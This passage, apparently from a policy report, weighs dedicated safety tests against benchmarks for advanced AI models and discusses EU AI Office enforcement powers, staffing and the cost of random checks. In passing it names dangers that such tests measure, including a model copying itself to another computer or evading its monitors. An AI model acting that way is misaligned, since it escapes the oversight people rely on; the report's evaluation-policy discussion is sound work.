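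A law could instead require every developer of an advanced model to run dedicated safety tests, which would directly measure dangers such as whether the model helps novices make a pathogen, copies itself to another computer or evades its monitors. Performance benchmarks provide little or no evidence about these dangers. If money and specialists were plentiful, requiring dedicated tests would clearly be the better rule for the most capable models. The Code already comes close to this rule by requiring open-ended testing and outside evaluators. Dual-purpose tests would be most useful for the many other models, for which a full set of dedicated tests would be out of proportion to the risk.

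Government-run testing deals best with conflicts of interest. Officials gain nothing from a low score, can test every company's models with the same set-up, and can include classified or dangerous material that no developer should hold. The European Commission has had the powers to do this since August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests within three weeks.

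Staff are the main constraint. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although the Code's chairs had backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100. A team of 36 can't examine every advanced model in depth, but it could take over the random checks in the illustrative standard. Suppose ten companies each released four models a year and tested each three times. Repeating two tests per round, on both versions of the model and with both set-ups, would take 960 runs a year and cost up to $960,000 plus staff time.
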